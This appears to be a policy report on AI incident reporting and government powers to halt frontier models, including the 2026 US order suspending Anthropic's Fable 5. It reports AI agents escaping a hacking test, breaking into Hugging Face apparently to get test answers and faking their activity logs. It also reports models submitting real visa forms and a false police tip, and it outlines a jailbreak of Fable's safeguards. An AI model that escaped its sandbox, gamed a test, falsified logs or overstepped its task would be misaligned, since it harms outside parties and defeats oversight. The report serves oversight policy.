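Tests shortly before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while developers use models internally, and that much depends on how developers monitor and control those models. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo is moving into that work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar view of the problem. In October, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. It offered to help write technical standards for developers and said it was not seeking to make any requirements mandatory.

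On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

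A government can draw only limited conclusions from a successful test. If a company's safeguards hold in one model, officials have evidence about that model, but its successor may be better at getting around the same safeguards. If AI does much of the work of building that successor, officials will also have less time to find out whether it is.

Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage these risks, possibly from inside the companies. Byrne, a member of the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Experts inside a company would learn more than AISI can by sending prompts, but they would need the right to tell the government what they found. The EU could already demand some of this information under Article 91, whereas Britain would have to pass a law or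 persuade the companies to agree.

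## How does a government find out that something has gone wrong?

A government may hear of an AI failure from the developer, a victim, an employee or another government. In mid-2026 the public learned of AI incidents from AI companies, from firms that AI agents had breached, and from independent researchers and government testers, according to GovAI's September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, but at the end of November *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

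### What a reporting rule has to settle

A reporting rule has to define an incident. Most laws define it by harm, such as deaths or damaged property. Harm is fairly easy to establish, but officials then hear of a problem only after it has done damage. A rule can instead cover any serious loss of control. Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency), took this approach in their voluntary guidance of October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the measures that keep people in charge. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected.

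One of Anthropic's models caused an incident of this kind in 2026. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, so a rule that covered only harmful incidents would have missed the episode. Hoefer points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that nobody had hacked the model, so it was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident either. The guidance also covers near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes an incident.

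The rule must also include a reporting deadline and a starting point for it. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the department heard in early October. If the deadline ran from discovery, Anthropic could have met a 15-day limit even though the police had held a false tip for more than two months. A deadline therefore does little unless developers must also monitor their agents. When agents in AISI's own July test attacked outsiders, AISI took up to three days to notice.

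Finally, the rule must name who reports and who receives the report, protect people who report honestly, and set out what the receiving agency does next. Existing laws are weakest on this last point.

### The rules in force

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds detailed deadlines. Developers can follow the code or show compliance with the Act in another way.

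| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Key definitions broadly follow California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
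| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models developed or operated in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay. Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
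| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What follows | The office reviews the report and publishes yearly anonymised summaries from 2027 | A new office administers the law and publishes yearly reports | The code requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

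SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a very high bar for a "catastrophic risk", which must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. For these companies, the maximum fine amounts to at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

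Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports about general-purpose models.

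Congress had not overridden the state laws by late November 2026. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. California can accept a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict as its own, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force, because a developer that chose to follow a document California had approved would violate California law if it broke the document's terms.

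No authority appears to have published a count or summary of the reports it has received. California's first summary isn't due until 2027, and New York's law isn't yet in force. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

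### A test agent gets out

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a large American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent finds a flaw in its isolated test environment, reaches the internet and uses a stolen password to enter another company's server. It copies a few files and leaves without damaging anything. The developer's engineers discover this on 8 February.

If California's law applied, the developer would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services by 23 February. But nobody has died or been injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for reporting is the clause on deception, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that only used a software flaw would probably not meet this test, but one that falsified its activity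 logs might. The developer would have to decide whether it did.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes safety evaluations like this one, but the exclusion covers deception only during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is not designed to make an agent deceive its developer. A company could still read the exclusion broadly, and the law does little to discourage this.

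The developer would probably not have to report the event in New York either, because the state's key definitions broadly follow California's. New York's earlier deadline, 11 February, would apply only if the event counted as an incident.

The EU is the most likely to find out. Under the code, the developer would have until 13 February to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, it could argue that a brief intrusion was not serious, or that it caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act itself. It could also argue that the Act doesn't apply because the developer had never put this model on the EU market.

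The case clearly fits the federal definition of a control incident, but the guidance containing that definition is voluntary. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The demand may persuade companies that depend on the White House's goodwill, but it sets no penalty for failing to disclose an incident.

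The company that owns the server might have to report the breach under data-protection law if the files contained personal information. But it might not know that an AI agent was responsible, so it could report the breach to a privacy regulator as ordinary data theft.

In a very similar case in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. About 700 agents took part, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. A California official nonetheless told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

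OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the AI Act may not have required it to. The company later asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In November a state report recommended expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). GovAI wants laws to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Such laws would cover the hypothetical case no matter how little harm it did.

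### Why reports go unmade or unread

Developers can't report what they haven't noticed, and they may not investigate early signs. OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. It later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only covering events in an 18-day period starting on 26 June. The groups also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Their report explains much about what the agents did but little about why OpenAI hadn't stopped them sooner.

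A company also takes a risk by being candid. A good report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the same information. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The investigation was reasonable, but it might lead another company to disclose less. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has tried to reassure developers that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

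Even a prompt report may achieve little. California's SB 53 requires only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Anyone can submit a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only those from developers. The reporting rules give it no power to demand logs, interview engineers or require repairs. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, which protects security details but means other developers may repeat a mistake because they never heard of it.

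The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies, so it may be unable to report when one is misused. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes University of Toronto research showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent reporting, which would let victims and researchers report incidents themselves.

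### How aviation got people to report

American aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake at the same airport. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

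The Federal Aviation Administration created a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which can't punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has received more than two million in total.

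Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within three working days. They can telephone the person who sent it before they remove names and other identifying details. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes many reports in a searchable database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the people who sent them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the fine or suspension as long as the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years. A pilot who has made a mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

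There are far fewer AI developers than pilots, so removing a company's name from a report about an escaped agent would hardly disguise who sent it. Anonymity would work better for individual engineers. Aviation's waiver of penalties is easier to copy. GovAI recommends trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and honestly. These should have limits like aviation's, or a company could repeat the same careless test and avoid punishment each time by reporting it. They would also need to specify whether victims could use the reports in lawsuits, since a regulator's promise not to fine a company doesn't bind anyone else.

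In aviation, operators must notify accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain serious incidents, and confidential reports supplement these compulsory ones. AI developers could similarly be required to report serious control incidents to a regulator, while companies and engineers could report near misses in confidence to a technical body that can't punish them, such as AISI or CAISI. The voluntary reports would help officials find new kinds of failure, but not measure how common they are, because some companies and engineers would report more readily than others.

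### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can reveal that a company has hidden an incident. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

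SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who sees that a colleague has deleted an agent's logs may not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but most of the incidents of 2026 weren't reportable, so failing to report them didn't violate SB 53. Protection is therefore weakest for employees who disclose incidents that officials may not otherwise learn about.

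New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous tips in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of the AI Act. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California and may find it hard to rely on an EU law against an American employer.

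### Telling another government

An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in another within minutes. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

Older hotlines have worked only when both sides wanted to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The rules for reporting nuclear accidents are a stronger model. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed a convention that requires countries to notify others of a nuclear accident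 that could affect them. The notice must include the time, place and likely cause.

Other countries can detect radiation from a nuclear accident, which makes the accident hard to hide. An AI incident may leave no clear sign of where it began, and warning another country about it might reveal what a government knows its own country's unreleased models can do. A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has no comparable federal requirement for AI developers, so American officials might first learn from the Chinese government that an American AI agent is out of control.

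### What the receiving agency needs

An agency that receives reports needs someone available at any hour to decide whether other people are in danger. It also needs investigators who can reconstruct what an agent did from long activity logs. The falsified logs at OpenAI showed that investigators can't rely entirely on the agent's own records, so they need separate records from the network and the computers involved. Companies may delete this evidence unless a rule makes them keep it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 400 people, lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas that need more work.

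The carnegie-style "trust but verify" approach depends on these skills.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), discusses laws such as SB 53, which let companies design their own safety practices while officials check the results. According to the report, how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

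An agency could handle these reports with a fairly small staff. Suppose it receives 100 reports a year, two people spend a day on each, and ten reports lead to investigations that each occupy four people for six weeks. That adds up to about 1,400 working days a year, or six to seven full-time staff. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five more. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, the whole team would cost about $4 million a year. If the law also covered near misses and the agency received 1,000 reports a year, it would need about eight more people to read them, assuming the number of investigations stayed the same.

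Investigators would need legal powers as well as skill. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, plans from developers to fix what failed, and checks that developers carried out those plans. A small team with no special powers could do the first reading of a report, but the agency would need access to a company's staff, logs and models to find out whether the same failure could happen again.

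## Can a government stop a model that is already in use?

In June 2026, the US government stopped two models that were already in use, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and had switched both models off for every customer by about 10 pm. It could act that quickly because the models ran only on servers that it and its cloud partners controlled. But the order also cut off American customers and people who were using the models to defend computers against attack. No court ever ruled on whether the order was legal.

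### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The two products share one model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations find and fix flaws in important software.

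| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way round Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline worldwide |
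| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the order |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

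Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing Fable's safeguards. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

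The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Americans could still lawfully use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that when Dario Amodei rang that night to say the models would have to come offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The official also said Lutnick had acted at President Trump's direction.

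The government has given more than one reason for the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick's letter instead cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Officials had worried about foreign access before Fable came out. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. The jailbreak may therefore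 have set off an order that some officials already wanted.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's findings on other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. The evidence suggests this jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. It does not show that Fable was safe, since someone might have found a worse jailbreak that released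 the model's full abilities.

### How much the government's own tests counted

The US centre, then called CAISI, appears to have tested the models days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and nobody had objected. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and that CAISI does the department's assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that evaluation. If Jassy's call did prompt the order, officials had less than a day to check Amazon's report before they gave Anthropic its deadline.

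The testers had more say over the models' return. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes it thought sufficient, but CAISI and the National Security Agency told it the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then developed a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that fairly summarises their view of the old safeguards, the centre's technical judgement would have been a weak basis for the shutdown.

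The fix did little to address the danger Lutnick had cited. Fable became available again to users around the world, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals.

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented the customer suing the government, but its description matches Lutnick's letter.

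### The legal dispute

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before companies send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and is normally secret. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

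Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern.

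The main objection is that using a model over the internet doesn't export anything. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

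Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer. Foreign companies can train a rival on a model's answers (distillation), so the department could argue that access gives away some of the underlying technology. But the rules on deemed exports don't cover the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. It would be odd to treat access to an AI model as an export because of a similar possibility.

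Other objections concern the order's breadth and how the department issued it. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the 2018 Act's interagency and public-notice process. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

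Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal framework plausible on its face. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the model from giving such instructions, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

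The courts never settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A developer that received a similar letter would have to comply within hours or risk prosecution, even if it was likely to win in court later. Kessler has also made clear that the threat extends to companies that haven't received a letter. He told Congress that developers now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order.

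### The delay to GPT-5.6

*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says that OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities before the launch on 26 June. At their request, and without needing a letter, the company began with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that on 7 July the administration gave the company a "green light" for a broad release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models and that "no such permission is required or granted".

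The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had good reason to praise the officials, since they would also see his next model. Still, the changes before launch suggest that testers had more influence here than in the decision to stop Fable.

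The delay lasted almost as long as the shutdown but did much less damage, because no business had yet built a product on GPT-5.6. This suggests that holding back a doubtful model is better than recalling it, provided officials can identify the danger in time. However, they also had the chance to examine Fable before its release.

### Other laws that could stop a model

The European Commission's text of *Article 93* of the AI Act sets conditions on the EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before requiring a company to reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", so on paper the most drastic measures have a less specific test.

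The Commission may talk to the company first and make any promises it offers legally binding, an approach that Christoph compares to EU competition law. Lutnick's deal with Anthropic was broadly similar, but the EU's version is a formal decision. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.

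The EU AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers, a spokesman warned that the European Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No recall appears to have followed by early December. An EU order would cover only the EU market, but companies could apply it more precisely than the American order, because a customer's location is usually easier to determine than their nationality.

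British ministers have no general power to order a developer to withdraw a model. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security, and existing law would be too slow or ineffective. The regulations lapse within 30 days, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers might be able to use them to stop a model that was already causing a disaster, but would find it much harder to justify using them over a worrying test result. Britain can also block takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, and its communications regulator can ask a court to block some websites that break online safety law, but neither power was meant for a model that is dangerously good at hacking. British customers lost Fable in June because of an American government decision that their own government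 could not reverse.

American law offers alternatives to export controls, but they are no better suited to stopping a model already in use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury has used it to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and it would not stop Americans from using a model.

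The Defense Production Act of 1950 was written to increase supply. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. A president might try to use the allocation power to keep computing capacity from a developer, but that would be a new and contestable reading of the law. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities during a war or under threat of one. This power is poorly suited to stopping a single model, because closing a data centre or network would also cut off everything else that depends on it.

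### Bills to create a halt power

Legislators have proposed new laws because no suitable one exists, including the Senate's draft bill to block unsafe models and the Ban Superintelligence Act in the House. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

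None of these had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The draft Great American AI Act might attract more support because it would require large developers only to have a licensed auditor. As Transformer points out, it would not make them follow the auditor's advice, so it would provide better evidence for an order without creating the power to issue one. The Remote Access Security Act would remove the strongest objection to the June order, but it would still apply only to foreign access.

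Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament in 2026, would let ministers direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, when national security is at risk. This might help ministers deal with a dangerous system running in Britain, but it would be of little use against a model on American servers. A court might also reject a direction that amounted to banning a product, because the bill's purpose is to protect networks from attack.

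### Designing a halt power

A law written for AI would first have to say what triggers an order to stop a model. If officials had to wait for a successful attack, they would often act too late. If any jailbreak were enough, they could stop every frontier model, since nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that grades a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it needs and how easily people can find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, at least on Anthropic's evidence. Developers shouldn't grade jailbreaks of their own models, but any trigger should include the comparison with existing tools, because stopping one model achieves little if attackers can switch to another.

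The standard of evidence for a shutdown order could depend on how long the order lasts. Suppose that switching off a popular model costs its users $50 million a day, and that officials fear an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. A three-day stop costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if it has at least a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing the attack. An 18-day stop costs $900 million, so it would need at least a 9 per cent chance. These figures are invented and leave out deaths and the cost of discouraging investment, but they show why a suspicion strong enough to justify a three-day stop may not justify an 18-day one.

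This suggests that a first order should be short and lapse unless officials produce stronger evidence. The June order had no end date, and the four House members had to ask Lutnick what would persuade him to lift it and who would decide. But CAISI, the National Security Agency and Anthropic took more than two weeks to agree on a fix, so a three-day order would have expired long before they finished. Officials would need to be able to renew the order, with a written explanation each time, or a dangerous model could return simply because its developer was slow to repair it.

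A minister can decide within hours, has access to secret intelligence and answers to voters, but may be tempted to punish a company or protect a favourite. Technical staff can judge a model better but are less able to weigh diplomatic or economic damage. The law could let a minister act only on a written finding from the testing agency, except when an attack is already under way. Kessler's committee hearing would have been more useful if such a finding had existed for June. This safeguard depends on the agency being independent enough to refuse to write what the minister wants.

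Orders also need the right scope. The ban on foreigners cut off allies and, because Anthropic could not check nationality, Americans too. Even with nationality checks, it would not have stopped an American criminal. A better law would list steps that developers can carry out, such as blocking one kind of request, limiting a model to verified organisations or switching it off completely. Anthropic eventually chose to block one kind of request, which Fable now passes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Narrow orders affect fewer users but rely on filters that attackers may get round. A complete shutdown is the safer first step when officials don't yet know how far a problem extends.

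The right to appeal does little good if the order ends before a judge hears the case, as Legion's experience shows. A law could require a hearing within a few days, with security-cleared lawyers to examine secret evidence. It could also let customers take part in the case, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill may prefer to settle. The model should normally stay offline until the judge decides. Otherwise, a company could keep a dangerous system running by filing a lawsuit.

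Finally, the services that depend on a model need protection when it is shut down. The June shutdown came without a transition period and hurt cyber defenders, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy. Approved organisations that protect critical infrastructure waited two weeks before they could use Mythos again. Governments could keep a list of essential users who would retain access under supervision, although every exemption gives attackers another organisation to break into. They could also require hospitals, banks and utilities to test a substitute model in advance. This would cost those organisations money, but it would also protect them against ordinary outages. Lawyers at Spencer Fane advise companies to write protections into their contracts, including notice of any threatened order and help moving to another model.

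### Models that anyone can download

All of these choices assume that the developer can switch the model off, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. Export controls may not apply, because the regulations contain an exception for widely disseminated software.

A government could still make the model harder to get by ordering the developer to remove the download, telling websites to delete their copies and forbidding cloud companies to run it. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run well, so these measures would stop many casual users. They wouldn't stop a criminal group with its own machines or a customer of a cloud company in another country. Downloaded models are also harder to fix. Anthropic could put its new filter in front of every Fable user at once, but someone with a downloaded model can ignore an update and train away the safeguards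 it came with. A security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, noted that past American attempts to control software exports, such as the restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, generally failed.

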